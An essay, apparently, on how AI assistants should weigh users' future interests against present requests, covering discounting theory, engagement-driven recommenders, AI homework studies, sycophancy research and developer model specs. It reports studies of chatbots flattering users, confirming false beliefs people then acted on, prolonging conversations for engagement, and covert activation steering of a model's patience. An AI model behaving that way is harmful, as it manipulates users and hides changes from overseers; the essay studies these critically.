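The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow she faces the same table, so she puts work off again. She ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans, worth 1.00. Both aims discount exponentially, and neither would cause procrastination by itself.

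Pitis shows that no way of combining such aims satisfies four conditions:

1. **Rational choice under uncertainty.** The combined preferences meet the standard axioms of expected utility. They contain no cycles, a possibility common to two gambles doesn't affect their ranking, and small changes in probability don't cause jumps.
2. **Dynamic consistency.** What she prefers today for tomorrow is what she will prefer tomorrow.
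3. **Pareto indifference.** If each separate aim is indifferent between two options, so is the combination.
4. **Coverage.** The method works for any rational set of aims, including aims with different discount factors, and every aim can affect the result.

The first and third conditions imply, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, that the combined value is a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. The first two imply that the value of any plan is today's reward plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. Suppose two plans differ only from tomorrow onwards, by D₁ for one aim and D₂ for the other. Discounting each aim by its own factor and then taking the weighted sum gives a difference today of w₁δ₁D₁ + w₂δ₂D₂. Discounting tomorrow's combined difference by a single factor δ gives δ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂). These are equal for all D₁ and D₂ only if δ₁ = δ₂ = δ, which contradicts the fourth condition,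 that the factors may differ.

The proof assumes that the weights don't depend on what has already happened. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) calls a reward Markov if it depends only on an agent's most recent experience. It proves that preferences fit such a reward only if placing the same step before two possible futures always shrinks the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that step. The procrastinator's combined preferences have no such factor, because a day's delay shrinks a gap in play by half and a gap in work by a tenth.

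Pitis avoids the contradiction by letting rewards depend on history. After each day, the system multiplies each aim's weight by its own discount factor, the same rule Millner and Heal use for groups. After one day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so she works, as she planned. The system needs to store only one extra number per aim.

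Under that solution, the system follows the user's first-day preferences on every later day. If she comes to value an occasional day off, it will never give her one. Pitis therefore suggests moving the stored weights a little towards her current preferences at every step. In an example where she gradually comes to want one day of play in ten, a system that carries over 90% of the stored weights each day lets her play once, makes her work for 14 days and then allows play every tenth day. Judged by her first-day preferences, this plan is worth 3.105, close to the maximum of 3.200. A system that carried over none of the weights would let her play for the first five days, and its plan would be worth 2.635.

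*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) also finds that memory can be necessary. It studies a system that serves several people with different discount factors and tries to maximise their total welfare, and it proves that a strategy that ignores the past can fall short of the best total. The paper gives an efficient method for computing optimal strategies, as long as the discount factors aren't extremely close together.

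### Where the theorems apply

These results apply when one plan has to serve several sets of time weights. The upkeep of Iris and Leo's house is one such case. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) gives another, in which an assistant books restaurants for five friends who often eat together and like different food. No single booking can please everybody, so the assistant has to remember whose tastes it has already served. Klassen and colleagues suggest scoring the assistant after every ten restaurants on how often each friend got their preferred kind. Multiplying the friends' scores together would penalise an assistant that neglected one of them.

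An assistant faces the same problem with a single user who discounts different things at different rates, like the person in Armstrong's example who discounts burgers much faster than health. Adding the discounted values of the two can produce a plan in which she keeps putting off healthy eating until the next day.

The theorems do not apply to an assistant that serves Iris and Leo separately, because it can use 0.99 for her savings and 0.90 for his without combining them. Millner and Heal give a similar example, in which twin sisters, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, inherit a fortune at sixty. A planner who gives each sister half and lets her spend it as she likes never has to choose a common rate. But if the planner returns ten years later, finds that Ada has spent most of her share on fast cars, and divides what is left equally again, some of Bertha's money goes to Ada. Millner and Heal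 expect most people to find this unfair, and the unfairness arises only because the planner treats the sisters' separate property as shared.

So the impossibility theorems don't show that personal rates are unworkable. They also don't show that a fixed rate is incoherent when users are separate, since applying the same exponential rule to everybody breaks no axiom of consistency. The objection to a fixed rate here is that it misrepresents how people value the future, and a compromise rate can misrepresent everyone at once. Suppose the assistant offers Iris and Leo individual loans with the same benefits and costs as the renovation loan. Each would want one, but an assistant fixed at 0.945 would advise both against it.

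### What a defence of a fixed rate would need to show

No single rate accurately describes what all users want, but even an assistant that means to learn each user's rate needs a number to start with, and it may have little evidence for months. A fixed rate is reasonable as a default that users can override. Its defenders would need to show that people understand the setting, find it and change it when it doesn't suit them, and that it does little harm in the meantime. When a choice is easy to undo, a default that is too patient is safer than one that is too impatient, because money in a savings account can still be spent. That doesn't hold for a pension locked until sixty, or for a trip with a parent who may not be well enough to travel next year.

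A more limited proposal corrects only present bias, as the long-run criterion does. In the earlier choice between 50 now and 100 in five years, a user with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95 values the later benefit at 46 and asks for the 50. With β set to 1, the later benefit is worth 77, so the assistant suggests waiting. Applying this correction to everybody would not harm users without the bias, because their β is already 1. But it leaves δ unchanged, so a user with δ = 0.95 and one with δ = 0.80 would still get different advice.

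Defenders of this proposal would have to show that a user's impatience is present bias and not a shortage of cash this month, and that her long-run view should prevail. In Ruggeri and colleagues' survey, a minority of participants showed the bias when choosing between sums a year apart. But questions about year-long delays could easily miss a bias that lasts for days, so the survey doesn't establish that most users are free of it.

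Transparency is a stronger argument for a single rate. If a company publishes one rate, outsiders can check whether the assistant follows it and notice if the company quietly makes a later version less patient. A rate learned from behaviour is harder to check, and if the assistant mistakes the effects of poverty for a preference for spending now, it may stop offering poor users ways to save. Ruggeri and colleagues criticise lenders and governments for similar assumptions about who thinks ahead.

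A personal discount rate could also be transparent to each user if the assistant showed her the rate and let her recalculate its advice. Defenders of a uniform rate would need to show that outside auditors can detect abuses that individual users would miss, such as worse advice for everyone on a low income. The auditors would also have to check the assistant's estimates of benefit, because it could apply the published rate faithfully and still reach any conclusion its developer liked by exaggerating how much users will enjoy something now.

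Differences in patience are an objection to every defence of one fixed discount rate except temporal neutrality. If timing alone never affects how much a benefit counts, the correct discount factor is 1 for everybody, and users who discount at different rates are making mistakes of different sizes. Pitis notes that an "objective" time preference of this kind would remove the impossibility, because every aim would have the same factor. But the system would sometimes act on preferences its users don't have.

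A neutral assistant could still respond to circumstances. Suppose the 50 now and the 100 in five years are sums of money, and prices rise by 50% a year. The later sum will buy what about 13 buys today, so the assistant should recommend taking the 50, even with every time weight set to 1. With the same weights, it should recommend waiting if prices were stable. If most measured impatience turned out to reflect inflation, risk and need, neutral weights would fairly often match what users want.

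Neutralists would still have to show that the remaining impatience is a mistake, and that an assistant may act on that judgement when a user disagrees. Even if they succeeded, they would have justified only a discount rate of zero. A developer who fixed the rate at 5% because it seemed moderate could not use neutrality to defend it.

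## Do present requests and later interests diverge?

The discount rate matters only if it changes what the assistant does. If nearly everything Alice asks for also serves her later interests, discount factors of 0.80 and 1 will usually lead to the same decision. So how much the rate matters depends on how often people ask for things that leave them worse off later, and on why they do it.

Suppose Alice orders a burger and later wishes she hadn't. She may be present-biased, in which case she would have said no if asked the day before. She may have lacked information, for example about how the burger would react with her medicine. Her preferences may have changed, perhaps because she has become a vegetarian. Or the restaurant may pay the assistant's developer for each order, so the assistant listed burgers first. Only present bias is a reason to use a different discount rate from the one in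 her request. Otherwise, the assistant should give her the facts, its designers should decide which of her preferences count, or the developer should stop taking the restaurant's money. (Neutralists would correct steady impatience too.)

Researchers have mostly studied situations where present requests and later interests are likely to conflict, such as social media, homework and quarrels. Their results don't show how often the two conflict in everyday requests, like looking up a train time.

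### How more use can mean less benefit

Companies usually infer what people want from how people behave. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, even though the guest hoped someone would take it away. In their model, a person scrolling through posts or videos has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's preferences count as the person's own.

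The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough. For each item, the person also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. After each item, the reflective self wants to go on with probability q. But with probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the person moves straight to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

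A visit therefore has two parts. At first, the person sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, she would like to leave, but her impulsive self carries on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W. The totals are

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

With invented values of v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0, a visit lasts 10 items and brings a benefit of 5. A company could lengthen it to 12.5 items by improving the content so that v rises to 1.52 and q to 0.92, which raises the benefit to 6.5. It could also reach 12.5 items by raising p to about 0.71, which cuts the benefit to 2.5. A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell which change it has made. If it keeps raising p, the benefit falls to zero when visits reach 15 items. Any further increase makes the person stop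 visiting, even though her visits had only grown longer until then.

Moreishness isn't always harmful, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. If enjoyment (v) rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in moreishness (p), the benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then starts to fall.

The company in this model wants to make its users happy, so the harm doesn't require a commercial motive. A lower discount rate wouldn't prevent the harm. A company that counted next year's visits as heavily as today's would still raise p until people were about to quit, because it would still measure users' benefit by the length of their visits.

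Users can try to correct such a system by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how patient they must be for this to be worthwhile. In one example, someone wants calm music while she works, but the service favors a singer she finds distracting because she listens to the singer for longer. Each time she skips the singer, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

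Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8. If most other users want the singer, she will refuse only if her effective horizon, 1/(1 − δ), is longer than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations, where δ is her discount factor per recommendation. This requires δ to be above 0.8. If the singer were worth 9.5, the horizon would have to exceed 20 recommendations and δ would have to exceed 0.95. A less patient user accepts the singer every time, so the service responds to her as it would to a fan.

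A dislike button makes this easier, even if pressing it takes some effort. If the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. Telling an assistant "no singers while I'm working" takes even less effort. But an assistant trained to maximise engagement would respect the instruction only if ignoring it lost her attention. Shirali applies the same reasoning to a therapy chatbot that can prolong conversations by validating whatever users say, even if this delays their progress.

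### Limits that people set for themselves

People who know that they are present-biased should want to restrict themselves in advance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested this with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. New limits took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't immediately override a limit when they reached it.

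Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limit-setting feature for three weeks. Most of them apparently recognised self-control problems in themselves, which Sugden doubted people often do.

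The delay until the next day makes this good evidence of present bias. Someone who thought scrolling was worth the time would have no reason to cap tomorrow's scrolling, and people are unlikely to have learned much about Instagram between setting a limit and hitting it.

Allcott and colleagues also paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, so scrolling is partly a habit. Participants predicted this lasting effect correctly. Yet when they heard three weeks ahead that the payments were coming, they hardly cut back beforehand, although that would have made the money easier to earn. They seem to know that scrolling today leads to more scrolling later, but to ignore this when they pick up the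 phone. A well-timed reminder might help, however much weight the assistant gives to later interests.

Allcott and colleagues combine both results in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on these apps, or 48 minutes a day. The amount varies widely between people. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that it is below 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. An assistant that corrected everyone for the average bias would interfere with many people who don't need help, and it would do too little for the worst affected.

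The harm is also smaller than one would expect from the number of minutes. The brief puts the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about 28 cents per excess hour. Across all American users, that is about $20 billion a year, while estimates of a single platform's value to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. So people can overuse something and still be much better off with it. The payments raised overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ), mainly because people could concentrate better. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could be chance. Neither had a detectable effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

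The participants volunteered, and the researchers helped them set limits that matched their own ideal use. Simply adding the feature to a phone would probably do less. The experiment took place in 2020, before short videos became so popular.

Engagement can also conflict with what people want at the same moment. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotional tweets hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users didn't prefer the political tweets it selected. No discount rate would close this gap, because the ranking maximises engagement rather than what users want. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced the angry content but may have shown people more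 of what they already agreed with.

### Answers now and exams later

A request for homework help is more like a request to a personal assistant. A student who asks for the answer finishes tonight's exercise but may be worse prepared for the exam. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised maths without AI, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a tutor built on the same model. The tutor gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. All the students then took an exam without AI.

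Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked American adults to solve fraction problems for about 15 minutes. Some had an AI assistant with access to the solutions, and the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used 30 months of records from a county in central China, where students started using AI tools at different times and by their own choice. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with a randomly chosen group allowed to use AI. They tested all the students immediately afterwards and again a week later, with no AI allowed in either test.

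| Study | Participants | While using AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, chatbot | Nearly 1,000 students in the whole experiment | Practice scores up 48% | Exam scores down 17% |
| Same experiment, tutor | As above | Practice scores up 127% | Exam scores about the same as without AI practice |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | 354 adults | More problems solved | 57% of problems solved, against 74% in the control group |
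| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 667 adults | More problems solved | 71% solved, against 77% |
| Strömberg and colleagues | 26,811 students | Homework scores up 18% | Monthly exam scores down 20%, entrance exam scores down 18% and 24% |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Little change in essay quality | Test scores up 0.27 standard deviations, both immediately and a week later |

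Immediate help often reduced what people could do later, but the undergraduates learned more with AI than without it. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Those estimates include a loss of 0.19 for the Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot and a gain of 0.34 for an AI tutor based on a course text.

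The effect on learning seems to depend largely on whether people use AI to explain the work or to do it. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without AI. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. In China, about 80% of AI users finished their homework implausibly fast and got high marks for it, and they accounted for most of the losses. Users who took as long over their homework as other students lost little. People chose how to use AI in both studies, so some of these differences may reflect the kind of person who asks for answers. The Turkish experiment avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the tutor at random.

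It is less clear that these students were present-biased. Liu and colleagues paid a flat fee, told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty, and didn't warn them that the AI would disappear. Taking the answers was a sensible way to finish the task. (The first experiment probably also overstates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants could pass that test by copying from the AI.)

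The Turkish students seem to have lacked information. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, those with the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as their classmates. Students who don't know that a shortcut harms their learning can't be giving that harm too little weight. Contractor and Reyes found mistaken expectations too. Undergraduates who hadn't been allowed to use AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25 percentage points, but the actual gain was 5. Those who had been allowed to use it estimated a gain of 4 points.

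The Chinese students had much more at stake, since the exams decide which high school and university they attend. Outsourcing homework for two years before such an exam seems short-sighted, but the students may also have underestimated how much practice matters. The loss after five months of use fell from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025, which suggests that students or their teachers were learning to use AI better. Strömberg and colleagues also have to assume that, without AI, users' scores would have changed in the same way as those of students who never took it up. If some students turned to AI because they were losing interest in school, part of the decline would have happened anyway.

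A chess experiment comes closer to isolating present bias because its participants knew the drawback of asking for help. *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes how Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave chess club members a training app for three months. Everyone received automatic tips at important moments, and one group could also ask for help at any time, including the best move. That group improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others, and the gap remained weeks later. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports a sample of 216 people, about half of them 18 or younger.

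Players used the extra help sparingly at first, but by the end they asked for the best move every three or four moves. In interviews, they said they understood that this would hurt their learning. Strong players did it too, and highly motivated players did it only somewhat less. Many also found the training less enjoyable, so it is hard to argue that they were knowingly trading some skill for fun.

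The researchers did not offer players a way to lock the help button in advance, which is the kind of offer that made the social media result convincing, so it isn't certain that players would have wanted one. The researchers suggest making players wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of requests in a session. If players in future experiments could choose these limits, the share who did so would directly measure how many want protection from their own requests.

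### Flattery and company

A chatbot that agrees with its user can also please her now and harm her later. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models of the time endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a second experiment, with 804 people and invented quarrels, the differences were 62% and 28%. In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers about 9% better and were more willing to use that chatbot again.

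Missing information explains this at least as well as present bias. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so its users judged the quarrel on a one-sided account. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation, so the study doesn't show whether anyone later regretted not apologising. An apology also benefits the other person, so part of the harm falls on someone other than the user. The high ratings give developers a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

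*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Most of them talked about personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, while the rest had no chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot felt better after each conversation than those with the neutral one, but they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The researchers found no effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt others understood them, or how open they were to being wrong.

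The fall in satisfaction seems to come from comparing friends and family with the chatbot. People in the flattered group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by friends and family, and this narrower gap accounted statistically for about 41% of the effect. If that is right, the chatbot changed what people expected from their friends without making those friends worse company. This is closer to changed preferences than to present bias, and giving more weight to people's future interests wouldn't settle whether to judge their social lives by the old standard or the new one. The effect is small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance.

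In a separate test, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels. Of the participants, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easiest to talk to. They didn't know about its possible effect on their social lives, so their choice doesn't mean they had weighed and accepted that effect.

In another long trial, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found that the assignment had no significant effect, according to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026). People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But this doesn't show that the extra use harmed them, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

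### Regret in real conversations

In the simulated shop described earlier, buyers had regrets because they lacked facts. Some conversations with real assistants are harder to classify. *Who's in Charge* (2026) describes people who had an assistant write important messages in their relationships, sent them, and later told the assistant that the words weren't really theirs. Some of them may have wanted a quick way out of a difficult conversation, which would be present bias. Others may not have foreseen how the message would sound.

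The same study found people who had acted, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators, on false beliefs that the assistant had confirmed. Most still held the belief and, like Bob after his conversion, expressed no regret. When people do regret a message, the method detects this only if they tell the assistant.

An assistant could learn more by asking beforehand. On a calm day, it could offer to hold any message Alice asks it to write during an argument until the next morning. If she accepts and later tries to send one at midnight, the assistant has the same kind of evidence of present bias that the phone limits gave. If she declines, it has little reason to second-guess her when she asks for such a message.

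## Who should choose the weight?

When the assistant offers to hold midnight messages, Alice makes the decision. But an assistant that manages her calendar and savings also makes many choices she never hears about, and something has to determine how much weight her future interests get in those choices. That weight could come from Alice, the company that built the assistant, the language model it runs on, or the law.

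### How people choose for others

In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels put experimental participants in roughly a designer's position. These "choice architects" decided which bundles of dated payments another participant, the chooser, could pick from. Although they could also give advice, they frequently removed the impatient options, believing this was good for the choosers.

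The choice architects removed impatient options even when every payment lay in the future. Present bias doesn't affect choices between future payments, so the long-run criterion would let a chooser take the earlier one if she preferred it. Concern about present bias could therefore explain the removals only when the impatient option paid out immediately.

Ambuehl and colleagues compared two ways people might project themselves onto others. A choice architect who regrets his own impulsive spending might remove the options he wishes he could resist. Or he might want other people to live up to his own aspirations, whether or not he finds those options tempting. The choice architects' interventions fitted the second pattern, which Ambuehl and colleagues call "ideals-projective paternalism".

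A designer's good intentions are therefore a weak safeguard, since the choice architects also thought they were helping. If the people who build an assistant aspire to save more and eat better, they may set it to favor users' future interests and sincerely think that is neutral. Unlike the choice architects, they can survey users, test several settings and correct a bad one. But they also have a commercial reason to give those interests too little weight if impatient users spend more time or money on the product. The experiment can't show which of these pressures would be stronger inside a company.

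Lawmakers may not be much more detached. The participants' choices in the laboratory also predicted whether they supported real paternalistic policies, so a discount rate written into law might reflect voters' aspirations for each other. Laws are easier to justify when they regulate procedure, for example by requiring companies to disclose the weight and let users change it.

### The patience of language models

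Even if its designer sets no weight, an assistant may not be neutral, because the underlying language model may already lean towards earlier or later rewards. This can affect the assistant's plans and advice.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency in 12 models by adapting a task that economists use with people. The model considers eight questions, each offering a choice between a small payment soon and a payment some weeks later, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. It then gives the number of the first question where it would switch to the later payment. The switching point implies a discount factor, which in this task could range from 0.62 to 0.95.

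The researchers repeated the task with different instructions. They defined a model's manipulability as its average discount factor when it was told to be future-oriented, minus its average when it was told to be present-oriented. The highest possible score was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The table shows how those two responded.

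| Instruction | Effect on the two reasoning models |
|---|---|
| Be future-oriented or present-oriented | Large shift in the requested direction |
| Act as a finance minister | More patient |
| Imagine living through a national disaster | Less patient |
| Act as an AI | Future-oriented choices |
| Be a person living in Iran, the USA or Europe | No clear difference |

Grok-3 and Gemma scored low because they gave the same answer on every trial. GPT-4o and the smaller of two Llama models also scored low, because their answers to the same question varied widely. GPT-4o even tended to discount more steeply when told to be future-oriented. Mazyaki and colleagues also compared the models with a sample of people and concluded that the models don't adapt to identity and circumstances as people do.

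An assistant should plan more patiently when Alice asks it to, so a high score isn't a fault in itself. The result for "act as an AI" is more worrying, because developers often begin an assistant's instructions by telling the model it is an AI assistant. If that line alone makes the model more patient, it gives the model a time weight that nobody chose.

The measured factors are a poor guide to how these models would plan a pension. The sums were tiny, and people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. If the factors cover four weeks, as the 19-cent question suggests, then even the highest one, 0.95, compounds to about 0.51 over a year. The task would then fail to distinguish a model that gives next year half the weight of this one from a model that weighs both years equally.

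Later work also suggests that models have no single stable level of patience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that, without any intervention, models chose very differently from people and their time preference seemed inconsistent between contexts. The researchers traced part of the process inside a model, where internal activity represents on a continuous scale how far away an outcome is, then turns this into a preference for one of two options just before the model begins its answer.

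Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, changed a model's patience without changing the wording at all. They worked with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, as follows:

1. They gave the model questions together with short-term or long-term answers and recorded its internal activity.
2. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart, which gave them a direction in that activity running from short-term to long-term.
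3. They pushed the activity one way or the other along this direction while the model made new choices.

On a task with varying sums and delays, steering strongly shifted, in both directions, the point at which the model would wait for the larger payment. Mráz and Shenk report that it can change the model's recommendations too. A company could adjust an assistant's patience this way, and the change would show up only in tests of the assistant's choices, not in its written instructions.

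DeepSeek-Reasoner, Grok-3-mini and Qwen3-32B all date from 2025. Newer models may answer more consistently, but consistency alone wouldn't make a model a good judge of how much Alice's future should count. In the voting study, models that weighed people's long-term interests often reached positions close to their own default opinions.

### What developers have written down

AI companies have begun to publish rules on how their assistants should treat users' later interests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user", not only to immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It also wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user asks for a bug to be fixed in a way Claude disagrees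 with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still attempt the fix the user wants.

Anthropic's test for whether users rely on Claude too much is whether they "would endorse" that reliance "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if she has said she wants to improve, she might not endorse having Claude write it for her. The same would apply to the chess players who wanted to get better but kept asking for the best move. The test is harder to apply when a user hasn't mentioned her aims, because Claude has to guess what she would endorse.

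The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets the assistant push back when a request seems to go against the user's best interests, as long as it respects her final decision. The assistant must also stay within the scope she has agreed to, even if going beyond it seems better for her, so it couldn't move Alice's bonus into her pension against her instructions. A later instruction normally replaces an earlier one from the same person. That rule alone would cancel Alice's diet instructions as soon as she ordered fast food.

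In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the new version includes an example much like Alice's. A user has asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask one question, then place the order if the user confirms. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without asking.

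In this example, the system follows the later request after a brief pause. That suits someone who wanted a reminder, but a person with a strong craving can confirm in seconds. Someone who wants more protection would have to set terms in advance, such as a 24-hour wait.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reasoning for this approach. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond if she had more time to think or saw consequences she had overlooked. She might regret sending an angry email, for example. The model can raise such points, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual view "as a decision the user has already made". This is a useful limit on judging by later endorsement, because it lets the assistant raise Alice's likely regret with her without letting it overrule her.

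Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The fondant example supports this complaint, because asking one question takes almost no effort. The right action is much less obvious when Alice hands over her savings and expects not to think about them for a year.

None of these passages from Anthropic or OpenAI gives a numerical weight. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules because rules can't anticipate every situation, and a single number would poorly suit decisions as different as dinner orders and pensions. But Anthropic concedes that judgement makes behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. For example, an auditor can check whether an assistant applies a discount factor of 0.95, but not whether it gives the future "appropriate weight".

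Anthropic also thinks firm rules make more sense where their absence would create incentives for manipulation. Engagement seems to be such a case, because a company can profit from keeping people talking. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The commitment is valuable, but to judge which time is "non-beneficial", the company has to decide how much a user's future interests count against their present ones. For example, an hour with a chatbot may be pleasant tonight but bad for next week's exam.

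Published rules also describe what companies intend, which may differ from what their assistants do. OpenAI acknowledged when it released the October revision that its current models didn't yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### Choosing an attitude to risk for someone else

An assistant that acts for Alice also needs an attitude to risk. Designers can similarly give every assistant the same cautious attitude or estimate each user's own attitude from her answers and past choices. Suppose the assistant can put $1,000 of Alice's savings into a safe investment that returns $1,050, or into a gamble with equal chances of returning $1,300 and $850. The gamble returns $1,075 on average, but many people would still choose the safe investment.

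A cautious default toward risk is easy to defend when the assistant knows little about Alice. If it gambles with her money without asking and loses, she has a serious complaint, whereas she usually loses less if it plays safe when she would have liked the gamble. But patience is the cautious choice only when Alice can easily undo it, so this argument for a single cautious attitude to risk doesn't also justify a single patient discount rate.

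Designers should set the discount for a user's impatience separately from the discount for her dislike of risk, because later benefits are often riskier. An assistant that mistook dislike of risk for impatience would give too little weight to her pension.

### Letting users set the weight

If Alice sets the weight herself, the designers don't have to guess at it, but few people know their own yearly discount factor. The assistant could instead show her where its advice would change. Recall the choice between a holiday worth 10 now, back treatment worth 14 in a year and a pension worth 30 in twenty years. With no present bias (β = 1), the recommendation depends on the discount factor as follows:

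| Yearly discount factor | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.71 | Holiday |
| Between about 0.71 and 0.96 | Back treatment |
| Above about 0.96 | Pension |

Alice doesn't need to know whether her factor is 0.80 or 0.90, because the advice is the same for both. She only has to consider whether it is above or below 0.96, and the assistant can ask her this as a concrete question about the treatment and the pension. It should also show her the estimated benefits, since she may disagree with those instead.

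The assistant still needs a default, and many people never change one, so it is important to tell users what the default is when it affects them. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the October 2026 Model Spec that would suit time weights. When the model helps someone compare job offers, it may use priorities they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. The assistant could likewise begin a savings plan by telling Alice that it counts each later year 5% less than the one before, and what would change if it didn't.

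OpenAI distinguishes between two kinds of default. The model may adjust defaults on style when the context suggests that a user would like something different, but it needs an explicit instruction to depart from defaults on matters like truthfulness. The weight given to a user's future interests belongs in the second group. Otherwise an assistant could give Alice's future interests less and less weight because she sounded tired, without anyone having decided on the change.

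The company offering the assistant to Alice may not be the one that built the model. Anthropic lets businesses that deploy Claude adjust its default behaviour and restrict what users can change, within limits Anthropic sets. A shop could want an assistant that favours buying now and has no patience setting. A sensible rule would let such businesses choose a starting weight but require them to disclose it and let users raise it.

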